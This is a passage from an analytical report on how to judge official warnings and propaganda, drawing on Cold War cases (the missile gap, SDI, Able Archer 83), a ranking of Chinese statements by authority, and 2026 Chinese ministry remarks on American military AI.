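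Colleagues in the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence were still wary, arguing that analysts should draw conclusions only about the propaganda itself and that going further was "dangerous". Terrazas also mentions internal assessments that the method could have predicted the Soviet break with Yugoslavia several weeks ahead. Those assessments are weaker evidence than the Korean estimate, because analysts made them after the break, when they knew which signs had mattered.

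### The missile bluff and the missile gap

In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1965), Horelick and Rush, a former FBIS analyst, studied a Soviet attempt to deceive the West about nuclear weapons. They compared what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what those leaders were able to do, and found a large difference.

In August 1957 Nikita Khrushchev announced an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach "any part of the globe". In November 1958 Moscow claimed to have begun series production of such missiles, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, was launched between the two announcements and made the boasts believable, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead a long way. Sputnik was an index in Jervis's sense, since it was hard to fake. It showed that Soviet engineers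 could build a powerful rocket, but Khrushchev also used it to support claims about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, for which it was no evidence. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and slow to prepare for launch, and the Soviet Union deployed only a handful.

American intelligence had photographs of only part of Soviet territory, so it projected future missile numbers from estimates of what Soviet factories could build. Some projections put the number in the hundreds within a few years. The expected Soviet lead became known as the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Weapons and Warfare attributes the overestimates partly to genuine fear and partly to political and institutional motives. The air force, for instance, had higher estimates than the other services and wanted more missiles of its own.

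Satellite photographs settled the question of whether the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The United States recovered the first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite in August 1960, and further missions photographed the places where missiles might be. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was lower still. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, made the American advantage public. He told business leaders that even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first.

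Gilpatric's speech was accurate, and it alarmed Moscow. Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, accused the Americans of preparing a surprise nuclear attack. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. Many historians think he did so partly to offset the American lead that Gilpatric had described.

Khrushchev's boasts were about Soviet weapons, not a rival's, so this case tests the three readings only indirectly. An analyst who took the boasts as a sign of confidence would have been wrong, because they hid weakness. That is a reason for caution about current stories in which a government praises its own military AI and dismisses a rival's.

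The escalation reading fits best here. The bluff helped persuade Americans that they were falling behind, and they responded by building missiles. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs even after its own satellites had shown that there was no gap. By then the programme had supporters in the air force, Congress and industry, which fits the mobilization reading of American talk about the gap. American alarm was therefore both sincere and useful, often for the same people.

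### Two booklets about the other side

In September 1981 the Pentagon published *Soviet Military Power*, a glossy booklet with photographs, maps and paintings of Soviet weapons. One illustration laid the outline of a Soviet tank factory over the centre of Washington to show its size. New editions followed for the rest of the decade. The booklet was meant for allied governments and the American public, and it appeared while President Ronald Reagan was asking Congress for large increases in military spending. In 1982 the Soviet defence ministry replied with a similar booklet, *Whence the Threat to Peace*, arguing that the two sides were roughly equal and that Washington was seeking superiority.

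Most of the hardware in the Pentagon's booklet existed, but the booklet was less reliable on research programmes. Mid-decade editions showed a laser installation at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test range, and said it might already be able to attack satellites. Podvig records in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that the Soviet Union had ended Terra-3, its missile-defence laser programme, in 1978, after the programme failed to show that it could stop a warhead. American visitors to Sary Shagan in 1989 found a laser far too weak for the role the Pentagon had suggested. The Pentagon had overestimated the laser's power because it had to infer it, rather than count something visible such as tanks.

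Historians can check the Soviet booklet's argument against East European archives. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* draws on records from across the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. The charge that Washington sought superiority also appears in private discussions. Czechoslovak analysts expected Reagan to put the alliance on the defensive, and Soviet officials worried that two accurate new American missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5, could destroy Soviet missiles on the ground. At their 1983 meeting, the alliance's defence ministers skipped the usual boilerplate and discussed how the West was pulling ahead.

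Officials told the world that the two sides were equal, but in private they told each other that they were losing ground. They were calmer about the risk of war in private than in the booklet, and did not expect an attack. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the chief of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that the Americans were preparing for war but were unwilling to start one. "They are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them," he said. He described the danger as the United States gaining enough of an advantage to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. East German observers even hoped that Western military budgets would squeeze social programmes and win votes for socialist parties.

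The archives support the threat-perception reading of the Soviet booklet if the threat is taken to be loss of position, which Soviet officials feared more than a sudden attack. The American booklet fits the mobilization reading better, given its timing and audience, though many of the officials behind it no doubt believed what it said. There is little support for the idea that the booklets caused escalation. Miles traces alarm in the Warsaw Pact to American missiles and policies, which would have existed without any booklet.

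A third campaign in the same years mainly targeted foreigners. NATO planned to station new American missiles in western Europe from late 1983, and Soviet officials had assured their allies that they would prevent it. Their heavy-handed propaganda told West Europeans that the missiles would make them hostages. The campaign failed, but the officials apparently believed its message, since they made the same argument in private and were frustrated that West Europeans had not accepted it.

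### Star Wars in the Soviet files

On 23 March 1983 Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles. The plan became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on lasers, interceptors and other technology, and critics called it Star Wars. Within days *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published Andropov's accusation that the Americans wanted to disarm the Soviet Union. The reasoning was that a defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Soviet officials and newspapers kept denouncing SDI for years.

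Most writing about SDI has relied on American sources, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out. Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior defence industry adviser in the Party's Central Committee. The papers include copies of official documents and notes from the time, and show how the private Soviet view changed.

In 1983 there was hardly any private Soviet view of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to compare with the public one. The commission that oversaw the Soviet defence industry held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of that year, and Podvig could not link the subject of any of them to SDI. Miles, by contrast, describes considerable anxiety about SDI among Warsaw Pact leaders. Both accounts can be right, because leaders could see at once what a working shield would mean, while their experts had yet to study whether it would work.

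The experts were soon sceptical. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Velikhov also helped lead a group of Soviet scientists who published reports on SDI, and Podvig thinks their conclusions were almost certainly very close to those of the secret study. In this case, the scientists' public claim that the American technology was overrated matched what the Soviet government had heard in private.

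The Soviet defence industry was still enthusiastic about SDI, because it could use the American programme to promote its own projects. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research packages, one mainly for ground-based defences and one for space weapons. The second also included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite then in development, including the *Mir* space station. Most of these projects predated SDI, and Podvig suggests that industry bundled them to secure more reliable funding. The leaders' worries about strategic stability played essentially no part in industry's case.

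The Soviet anti-satellite weapon Kontakt was a direct reaction to a threat. In 1984 the United States twice tested a missile that a fighter aircraft could launch at a satellite, and two weeks after the second test Moscow ordered a similar weapon. Its makers said that they needed what the Americans had. They did not present it as an answer to SDI, although SDI dominated public argument.

SDI seemed to matter most in October 1986, when Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik. The Soviet side offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, asked for countermeasures. By July 1987 the armed forces and industry had a detailed plan. Under the plan, missiles could burn their engines more briefly, spin to spread the heat of a laser, or carry several second stages that would separate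 early and give the defence more targets. Cheap weapons could attack the American satellites. Most of this used proven technology. Podvig argues that the plan gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms cuts without first settling the SDI question, and they effectively dropped the issue later that year.

The Soviet Union campaigned against weapons in space while its own engineers were building Skif-DM, a spacecraft meant to prepare the way for a laser that could attack satellites. After the Reykjavik summit, officials removed everything from its planned flight that might resemble a weapons test, probably because such a test would have undercut their position in the negotiations. The spacecraft launched in May 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by September. The episode gives some support to the idea that a state can constrain itself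 by condemning a rival's weapon, at least when it is negotiating about that kind of weapon.

The archives support each of the three readings at a different stage. The early protests reflected real concern about the strategic balance, but not a detailed estimate of the technology. Mobilization took place inside the state, where ministries used the American programme to win funds. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders wanted limits on SDI partly because they could not otherwise resist their own defence industry. Some of the public alarm about the American programme therefore came from worry about a Soviet one.

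The Soviet Union also escalated. Podvig (2013) concludes that instead of discouraging investment in missiles, SDI had "exactly the opposite effect", because the Soviet Union began several projects to defeat a missile shield. It tested a gliding warhead from one of these projects in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, presenting it as part of its response to newer American defences. In this case, though, the Soviet Union was reacting to a funded programme that the US president had announced.

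### Operation RYAN and Able Archer

The best-known claim that Soviet fear almost led to nuclear war concerns events in 1983. Relations were already bad when a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. In November NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the exercise's scenario, which began with fighting in Yemen and went on to Soviet conquests in Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. The dates of the exercise were in doubt for years. *War Scare* (Unredacted, 2017) used a declassified air force report to correct an account that dated the exercise from 2 to 11 November. The nuclear rehearsal lasted from 7 to 11 November.

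According to the alarming account of Able Archer 83, Soviet leaders suspected that the NATO exercise was cover for a real attack, and a KGB project called Operation RYAN had prepared them to think so. RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", aimed to detect Western preparations for a first strike. In February 1983, the KGB sent some of its foreign posts preliminary instructions to watch for full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, the evacuation of museums, the mass slaughter of livestock and officials leaving dinners abruptly.

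The source for the link between RYAN and Able Archer is Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found the telegram in an archive.

American officials disagreed about what had happened. An intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not perceived a genuine danger of imminent war. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote it, later described the Soviets as "just rattling their pots and pans". Leonard Perroots, an air force intelligence chief in Europe during Able Archer, thought that war had been close, and said so when he retired in 1989. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board then reviewed the evidence. In 1990 it criticised the 1984 estimate and concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow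 "on a hair trigger". The board also described RYAN as part of a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded reports and the reports made them more anxious. It wrote that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about Able Archer, but that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

The board's report became public in 2015. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones, 2008) had already called the events of 1983 a dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation. Jones later published a collection of documents and argued that Soviet leaders were preparing for a surprise attack.

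Miles rejects this, starting with RYAN. In 1983 it was a research project in a KGB institute, where scientists hoped a computer could weigh many kinds of intelligence at once. The Warsaw Pact's intelligence services were still arguing about which signs to include and did not finish the list of 292 until 1986. Few professionals trusted the project. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, considered it a waste of time. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Party official, pointed out that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese for missiles. He thought Soviet systems deserved similar doubt.

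Miles then examines what the Warsaw Pact knew about the exercise. In September the East German defence minister told the country's leader that it would unfold as in earlier years. A military briefing described the scenario accurately and added that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Soviet General Staff was listening to the signal NATO used to check its nuclear communications, and a former officer said they expected to recognise a real order. Some Soviet forces did raise their alert, but they stood down on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, which would have been a strange time to do so if they feared a hidden attack.

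The Politburo's behaviour supports the same conclusion. It held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise had never come before the Politburo.

This is strong evidence against the claim that Soviet leaders came close to launching a strike. It is weaker evidence about what officers at particular bases or KGB posts believed. The most relevant files in Moscow remain closed, and some of the strongest testimony that there was little alarm came decades later from officials who might not have wanted to admit to panic. Still, the alarming account needs more proof than the calm one, and it rests largely on one defector's memory and on Western documents. Miles points out that American officials' belief that the Soviets were afraid does not show that they were.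 In *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's work, Torigian (2021) recalls other famous Cold War stories that are probably untrue, including the one about Khrushchev banging a shoe on a table at the United Nations.

The records partly support the view that Soviet alarm in 1983 reflected real fear. Leaders feared that the balance was moving against them and that war could start by accident. In June, Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, told the former American ambassador Averell Harriman that war might come "through miscalculation". The records do not show that Soviet leaders expected NATO to attack that November. Ermarth's view that the Soviets were voicing alarm for political effect looks sounder than the 1990 review allowed, although it underrates how worried they were.

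Contrary to the escalation reading, believing that the Soviets were frightened, perhaps more frightened than they were, made Reagan want to reassure them. In mid-November 1983 he wrote in his diary that they were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a markedly more conciliatory speech about relations with Moscow.

### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

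The missile gap closed because early ICBMs needed large launch sites that a camera in orbit could find. Analysts cannot count software from satellite images. A drone that a person steers and one that picks its own targets may look identical from above, and an army can copy a targeting program to any number of headquarters without building anything new. Satellite images can show data centres and drone factories, but not whether a data centre is running military software or whether that software can tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

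A bluff about AI, or an exaggerated fear of it, could therefore last longer than Khrushchev's missile bluff did. A government would also give up more by correcting it. Gilpatric could announce the American advantage without making any missile less useful, but a government that showed exactly how its software finds targets would help its rival evade that software. Official claims may understate or overstate what a system can do, and there is nothing like the Corona satellite film to check them against.

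SDI is a closer parallel to military AI than the missile gap is. People then also disagreed about whether a technology would work, and industry on both sides had reasons to overstate what it could do. But Soviet physicists could draw on years of laser experiments when they estimated that prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Nobody can date the next advance in AI with similar confidence. The countermeasures that reassured Soviet leaders in 1987 would also have taken the Americans years to overcome. Decoys and jamming work against some military AI, but the owner can update the software, perhaps within days, and the rival may not know that it has changed.

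Outsiders have some evidence about rivals' military AI, because armed forces capture each other's drones, companies publish some of their models, and wars show how systems perform. The 2026 campaign against Iran gave foreign officers more to study than any peacetime announcement could. Each source gives a partial view of one system at one time.

RYAN was an early attempt at a decision-support system, and it would have fed leaders a stream of ambiguous signs. Its reports could be misleading because KGB posts had to pass on alarming information even when they doubted it. The danger was limited in 1983 because the software was unfinished and the people around it distrusted computers. A modern version could scan a rival's newspapers, troop movements and official travel within minutes, and it might count reprints of one article as separate warnings. Officers who rely on such a system would be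 less likely than Wolf or Zagladin to dismiss it.

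## Chinese warnings in past crises: case studies and text statistics

China has threatened force many times since 1949, and has used it often enough for analysts to compare its warnings with what happened next. Most Chinese records of these crises are still closed, so analysts can see whether troops attacked but can rarely tell what the leaders feared. This makes the test cruder than George's comparison of broadcasts with Goebbels's diaries.

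### Ranking statements by authority

*China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, sorts Chinese statements about a dispute into three groups and ranks each group by authority. As a crisis deepens, the statements come from higher ranks and their wording moves from complaint towards open threat.

| Rank | Leaders | Official protests | *People's Daily* |
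|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | General secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| 2 | Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign ministry statement | "Commentator" article |
| 3 | Minister or head of a Central Committee department | Foreign ministry spokesman's statement | "Observer" article |
| 4 | Provincial party chief or governor | Comment at a foreign ministry press briefing | Other semi-official bylines |

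Unlike news reports and ordinary signed columns, editorials and commentator articles in *People's Daily* represent the newspaper as an institution and, through it, the Party's Central Committee. *PLA Daily* also publishes editorials and commentator articles, but Godwin and Miller place them at least a step further from the central leadership. They treat Xinhua as authoritative only when it transmits a text as authorised.

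The ranks depend partly on judgement. In the table, observer articles rank below commentator articles, yet Godwin and Miller call an observer article from August 1999 highly authoritative. It ran under a byline that had not appeared since the 1960s. Editors have also stopped using the "editorial department article", which was once the most senior format. An analyst has to know the newspaper's current habits, and a list from 2013 may already be out of date.

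The wording of Chinese warnings has its own scale of severity. Near the bottom, officials accuse a rival of "playing with fire". Stronger warnings say that nobody should mistake China's restraint for weakness, then that its forbearance has limits, and then that the rival will get the punishment it deserves. At the top, officials say that the rival has forced China to counterattack. Many of the milder phrases also appear in low-ranking commentary, where they mean much less, so Godwin and Miller advise analysts to check who issued a warning before interpreting its wording.

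### Vietnam, 1978–79

In 1978 China was trying to stop Vietnam, a Soviet ally, from dominating Cambodia. It also had a border dispute with Vietnam, and its warnings about the border rose through the ranks over seven months:

- **26 and 29 July 1978:** Local border officials protested that Vietnam was pushing ethnic Chinese people into China.
- **August and September:** A vice foreign minister took up the border incidents at talks in Hanoi. On 4 September *People's Daily* published its first commentator article on the border.
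- **7 November:** The foreign ministry, which had begun protesting in its own name in October, said that Hanoi should not take Chinese restraint for "weakness and submissiveness".
- **10 November:** A *People's Daily* editorial asked, "How far will you go?"
- **13 December:** Li Xiannian, a vice premier, said that "China's forbearance has limits".
- **25 December:** Another editorial told Hanoi not to complain later that it had received no clear warning.
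- **17 February 1979:** A government statement announced that China had been "forced to counterattack", and the invasion began.

Godwin and Miller interpret the November editorial as an implicit threat of force, and the December one as a sign that Beijing had decided to fight. They infer the decision from the wording and from leaders' later statements rather than from meeting minutes, so its date is uncertain. China attacked Vietnam 54 days after the December editorial. *People's Daily* had used almost the same phrase about India on 22 September 1962, 28 days before Chinese troops attacked there. The phrase preceded both wars, but by different intervals, and the Vietnamese still did not know where or when China would attack.

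The warnings were about border incidents, but they grew sharper when Vietnam made moves elsewhere. The November editorial appeared a week after Vietnam signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union, and the December one on the day Vietnam began its full invasion of Cambodia. An analyst who took the complaints literally would have correctly expected force but misjudged what worried Beijing most. Similarly, a Chinese complaint about an American weapon could really be about the alliance deploying it.

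### Taiwan, 1995–96

On 22 May 1995 the US State Department agreed to let Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president, visit Cornell University, after months of assuring Beijing it would not. The next day Qian Qichen, China's foreign minister and a vice premier, protested to the American ambassador, and the foreign ministry issued a formal statement. Within a week Beijing had cut short or postponed several official visits. A commentator article on 26 May said China "absolutely will not tolerate" a violation of its sovereignty. Lee went anyway, and on 9 June, during the visit, another commentator article said Washington would "pay a price". A week later China called its ambassador home.

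China then took military action but did not attack Taiwan. It began firing missiles into the East China Sea on 21 July. Ten days later the defence minister, Chi Haotian, said that China would not "give up use of force" over Taiwan. The army practised landings in November, and in March 1996, just before Taiwan's presidential election, it fired missiles into the sea near the island's largest ports.

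The ranking does distinguish this crisis from the one with Vietnam. In 1995 the statements started high in the ranking and rose little after that. Godwin and Miller's chronology of that summer includes no *People's Daily* editorial or government statement, and until late July Chinese officials mostly threatened to damage relations with Washington. Before attacking Vietnam, China published three editorials and said outright that it would counterattack.

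A later dispute over Taiwan is harder to interpret with this method. In July 1999 Lee described Taiwan's relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state" relations. Jiang Zemin, who was general secretary and president, said twice that September that China would not renounce force. *People's Daily* published six commentator articles between 7 and 16 September. Godwin and Miller rate these as the clearest and most senior warnings since the Cold War, but China did not attack. The warnings faded after President Clinton reassured Jiang and Taiwan's bid for a United Nations seat failed. The threat may have worked, or China may never have meant to fight, and the public record would look the same in either case.

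A high-ranking warning therefore shows that a government has publicly committed itself, but not that it will attack. The commitment may expose its leaders to audience costs, the political penalties for backing down.

Low-ranking statements are not a reliable sign of safety either. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Carter 2021) reports that before Chinese troops killed about 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash in Ladakh on 15 June 2020, the public warnings were mainly foreign ministry statements and, nine days earlier, news footage of Chinese reinforcements. Carter thinks China probably planned the violence, although a confrontation between patrols can also get out of hand. Carter also says Beijing sometimes prefers to move troops without publicity, so that the other government's spies notice but either side can back down without losing face. The ladder of public statements seems better suited to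 major wars than to limited clashes.

### Signals and noise after social media

Chinese officials and editors can now threaten foreigners directly online, which makes it harder to tell who has authority. *Deciphering Chinese Deterrence Signalling in the New Era*, a 2021 report by the American research organisation RAND, offers a framework for addressing this. *The Signal and the Noise* (RAND, 2021), by one of the same researchers, summarises the framework as five things for an analyst to consider: the strategic context, the message's content, its intended audience, the authority of its source, and its scope, meaning how widely other official channels repeat it.

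For policymakers in a hurry, RAND reduces this to six yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the foreign ministry, the defence ministry or a higher body criticised the foreign action and warned against more?
2. Have trusted intermediaries, such as former officials, passed on the same message?
3. Has China applied several rounds of non-military pressure, such as trade restrictions?
4. Has it moved forces closer?
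5. Has it held exercises nearby?
6. Has it tested weapons it would need for this particular conflict?

Only two of the six are about words. On its own, the Chinese defence ministry's 2026 warning about American military AI would count towards only the first.

In the summary, RAND applies the framework to a May 2021 tweet by Hu Xijin, then editor of *Global Times*. Hu wrote that Chinese missiles would very probably hit Australian bases if Australian troops came to fight in the Taiwan Strait. RAND judged this to be noise because Hu did not represent the government's official view, Chinese-language state media had not spread the threat widely, and no ministry had repeated it. China had put economic pressure on Australia, but over other disputes, so RAND answered the framework's question about such pressure with only a partial yes. Still, the tweet suggested that war with Australia had become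 an acceptable topic of debate in China.

The verdict is sensible but untested. Hu's threat applied only if Australia joined a war that has not happened, so the absence of Chinese missile strikes doesn't show whether the verdict is right.

### A million articles

Close reading works for a handful of crises. In *China, DIME, and innovative deterrence methodology*, Fisher, Klein and colleagues (2025) instead used software to score the tone of English-language articles from *People's Daily*, *Global Times* and the Chinese foreign ministry. Their main sample has 1,090,808 articles from 9 April 2009 to 31 December 2022. *Global Times* supplied 61% of them and the foreign ministry 0.2%.

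The software used two published word lists, AFINN and Bing. AFINN gives each listed word a positive or negative value, and an article's score combines the values of its words. Fisher and colleagues then searched for articles about foreign diplomatic, information, military and economic pressure (the "DIME" of their title). The military search terms included American, Taiwanese and allied exercises, arms sales, military aid and AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. To find articles about information pressure, they searched for the word "propaganda" and for Freedom House, Reporters Without Borders and Human Rights Watch, which criticise censorship and human rights abuses. The table gives average AFINN scores, with the number of articles in brackets.

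| Subject of article | *People's Daily* | *Global Times* |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 4.54 (408,025) | 2.85 (644,276) |
| Diplomatic | 6.76 (5,229) | 5.32 (7,897) |
| Military | 3.85 (283) | 0.62 (596) |
| Economic | 0.20 (5,733) | −1.24 (13,547) |
| Information | −6.69 (562) | −9.59 (1,201) |

Articles about critics of censorship and human rights abuses scored 11 to 12 points below ordinary coverage. The standard deviation for individual articles is about 15 points in *People's Daily* and 16 in *Global Times*, so this is a large gap, roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. For military subjects the gap was 0.7 points in *People's Daily*, which could easily be chance, and 2.2 points in *Global Times*. The paper also reports the gaps as percentages, such as 436.5% for information articles in *Global Times*, but these mean little because the scale has both negative and positive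 values.

Fisher and colleagues offer several explanations. Criticism of censorship may threaten the Party's legitimacy, whereas a foreign military exercise supports its claim that the world is hostile and may rally the public. Exercises are also routine, and officials may want to look composed. Or Beijing may respond to both in kind, answering foreign exercises with its own rather than with words.

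If that last explanation is right, a calm article about an American exercise could appear while the PLA was seriously worried and preparing a response. Under the other explanations, too, tone depends on what the Party wants its audience to feel. In these figures, coverage of Reporters Without Borders is more hostile than coverage of the US Navy, and under none of the explanations is hostile tone a measure of military fear.

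The averages also make the contrast look clearer than it is. Articles about Taiwan's annual Han Kuang exercise were negative 62.9% of the time in *Global Times* and 75.0% in *People's Daily*, compared with 62.3% and 41.7% for articles about Freedom House. Only coverage of Reporters Without Borders, about 86% negative in both papers, was clearly more negative than coverage of the exercise. Pooling Han Kuang with arms sales and military aid hid a strong reaction to the exercise that concerns Beijing most directly.

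Word lists pick up an article's subject as well as its attitude. A report rejecting accusations of torture contains the negative word "torture", while a threat to defend peace with a strong army contains the positive words "peace" and "strong". Searching for "propaganda" selects articles that already include a hostile word. The foreign ministry's average score was 47.88, far above the newspapers', perhaps partly because its texts are longer and word scores are summed across each text.

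The method also gives every article the same weight, so a government statement that its forces will counterattack counts for no more than a *Global Times* column, the mistake the ranking by authority is meant to prevent. Changes within one source are more useful. From 2021 the foreign ministry's texts on the South China Sea became very negative. In 2021 and 2022 they were more negative than state media, a pattern Fisher and colleagues had not found in their earlier work on Russia, Iran or North Korea. But the ministry began publishing far more in English in 2020, so some of the change may come from what it chose to translate.

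None of the study's search terms concerned military AI, and it did not cover Chinese-language articles. Its warning about tone probably applies to AI, but its scores do not.

### The warnings that nobody studied

Case studies of crises tend to make warnings look more reliable than they are, because researchers choose episodes that people remember. Godwin and Miller name four in which China used force after its warnings: Korea in 1950, India in 1962, the Soviet border in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. They name five in which it stopped short of force: the American war in Vietnam and four disputes over Taiwan. Force therefore followed in four of nine cases, or 44%. Nobody knows how many forgotten episodes there are in which China issued similar warnings but did not use force. If there were 20, for example, the rate would be four in 29, or 14%.

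Between September 1958 and December 1971, China issued 497 numbered "serious warnings" to the United States, mostly over military flights and patrols, without significant consequences. Russians still call an empty threat "China's final warning". The warnings were routine protests, and few resembled a *People's Daily* editorial about counterattack, but an analyst who counted them without ranking them by severity would have repeatedly expected war.

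Harsh words can even accompany a moderate policy. *The Art of Persuasion* (Wang, 2025) attributes Chinese media campaigns over border disputes to gaps between public opinion and government policy. The government tries to mobilize the public when it is more moderate than the policy, but if the public is more hawkish, tough coverage may instead satisfy angry readers while the government avoids a fight.

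Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone rereading the December 1978 editorial knows that an invasion followed. A fairer test would take every *People's Daily* editorial and commentator article over several decades, have people grade the threats without knowing what happened next, and then count how often force followed each grade. It would also need to include attacks that came with little warning.

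### Grading a Chinese statement

1. Find the original text and its author. Chinese media vet a leader's words before publishing them, so a foreign report of the same remarks needs more caution.
2. Look for the author or format in the table of ranks. Treat *Global Times*, personal social media accounts and ordinary Xinhua features as unranked, and put *PLA Daily* commentary at least a step below its *People's Daily* equivalent.
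3. Compare the rank with that of earlier statements on the same subject.
4. Read the wording only after settling the rank. Note whether it includes a demand and a consequence, or only abuse.
5. Check whether other ranked sources repeat the message, and whether they do so in Chinese.
6. Look for matching action, such as troop movements, cancelled visits or trade restrictions.

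## What Chinese outlets say about American military AI

Chinese state media criticise the United States on many subjects, recently including military AI. Before drawing conclusions from a complaint about American targeting software, an analyst needs to know how often similar complaints appear on other subjects and whether those about AI differ.

### Counts of editorials and videos

The fullest count comes from *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda*, in which Carothers examined four *People's Daily* columns on world affairs. The columns ran nearly 7,000 pieces between 2004 and 2023, and Carothers read all 1,776 that mentioned the United States at least four times. Carothers noted which pieces contained an anti-American message and developed categories from the reading instead of setting them beforehand. A message counted as anti-American if it was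 broadly critical of the country, its government or its society, whether or not the criticism was fair.

Three narratives emerged. In the first, America is a dangerous hegemon that uses force recklessly and bullies weaker countries. In the second, it has poor moral and social values, so its lectures on human rights are hypocritical. In the third, it is in decline and attacks China because it fears losing its position. All three became more common after 2018, and each peaked between 2019 and 2022. In 2019 and 2020, the four columns published a piece with at least one of these narratives every 3.4 days on average.

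Some of the variation follows diplomacy. The share of critical pieces fell in 2015 and 2017, when Beijing was trying to improve relations, and dipped slightly in 2023 around a summit between the two presidents. Other changes had domestic causes. In February 2020, while the Chinese government was being criticized for its handling of COVID-19, state media suddenly began writing about how many Americans die of flu. Carothers concludes that the narratives present America as a threat and make China's system look better by comparison, and expects some of this to continue even if relations improve.

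One person coded the pieces, so another reader might have classified some of them differently. Carothers also calls all the pieces editorials, but in the ranking that Godwin and Miller use, columns like these are semi-official bylines, several levels below a formal *People's Daily* editorial.

A study of CGTN, the network for viewers abroad, covered 50 English-language videos, the first results for "Artificial Intelligence" on its YouTube channel on 11 March 2021. The videos expressed pride in Chinese applications of AI and hope of catching up with the United States. Presenters suggested that Americans were scared of China's progress, and hosts and guests discussed fears about what AI might do to people, chiefly lost jobs and the misuse of personal data. YouTube's search ranking determined the sample, so it reflects what a foreign viewer would have come across and may not represent CGTN's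 output as a whole.

Neither study is about military AI. The closest study to that topic is *Silver Tongued* (Ellis, 2026), a master's thesis on Chinese official language about autonomous weapons. Ellis coded 31 documents line by line, 15 for international audiences and 16 for domestic ones, and argues that Beijing deliberately tailors its message to each. Abroad it presents itself as committed to regulation, while at home it keeps the freedom to govern such weapons on its own terms. Differences between the two sets of documents are good evidence of tailoring, but Ellis is inferring that the hedge is intentional, since ministries with different jobs could produce the same pattern without a plan.

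Nobody seems to have counted Chinese stories about American military AI. Li and colleagues have released a dataset large enough for such a count, but it ends before the Iran war and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the two events that prompted most of the texts below. For 2026, the only available method is close reading, and a handful of texts is too few to establish what is typical.

### Two ministries in March 2026

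The foreign ministry commented first, after a Shenzhen TV reporter asked about reports that the Pentagon and leading AI companies were discussing a project to scan China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks with AI tools for flaws to exploit in a conflict. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published spokesperson Mao Ning's reply in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), dated 3 March. Mao called the United States the main source of instability in cyberspace and said it had been attacking Chinese infrastructure, and preparing access for later attacks, since before AI was available. Mao also accused Washington of making technology companies serve its military aims.

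Mao's answer is the best evidence for the threat-perception reading among the 2026 texts, although a spokesperson's answer to a question ranks low as evidence and the English text is for foreign governments and journalists. Mao discussed a particular American capability and particular Chinese targets, and did not promote any wider Chinese plan for governing AI. Mao also said that China had expressed its "deep concern" to Washington through several channels, which American officials would know to be true or false. The promise to protect China's networks "with all measures necessary" is vague, but it is at least a statement about China's own future conduct. By Mao's account, though, the worry about American hackers is older than the AI tools.

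China's Ministry of National Defense issued its warning eight days later, less than two weeks into the war with Iran. A journalist had asked Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, deputy head of the ministry's press office, about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of companies' AI and the American military's use of AI in Venezuela and Iran. The ministry's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military uses of AI must remain under human direction and not run out of control") lists four faults: militarising AI without limits, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, letting it influence decisions about war too much, and giving algorithms power over life and death. Jiang said these could lead to a loss of control, and even to the disaster in *The Terminator*, a 1984 American film in which AI-controlled robots fight humans. Jiang also said China wants humans to direct military AI and the United Nations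 to have the central role in international rules.

Jiang never named the United States as the offender. The journalist brought it up in the question, but Jiang mentioned it only as the country that made the film. Jiang was also less specific than Mao and did not mention an American system that endangers China. A spokesman of this rank can put a complaint on record without committing the leadership to anything, and Jiang's wording would suit a speech at the United Nations.

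### One warning in three versions

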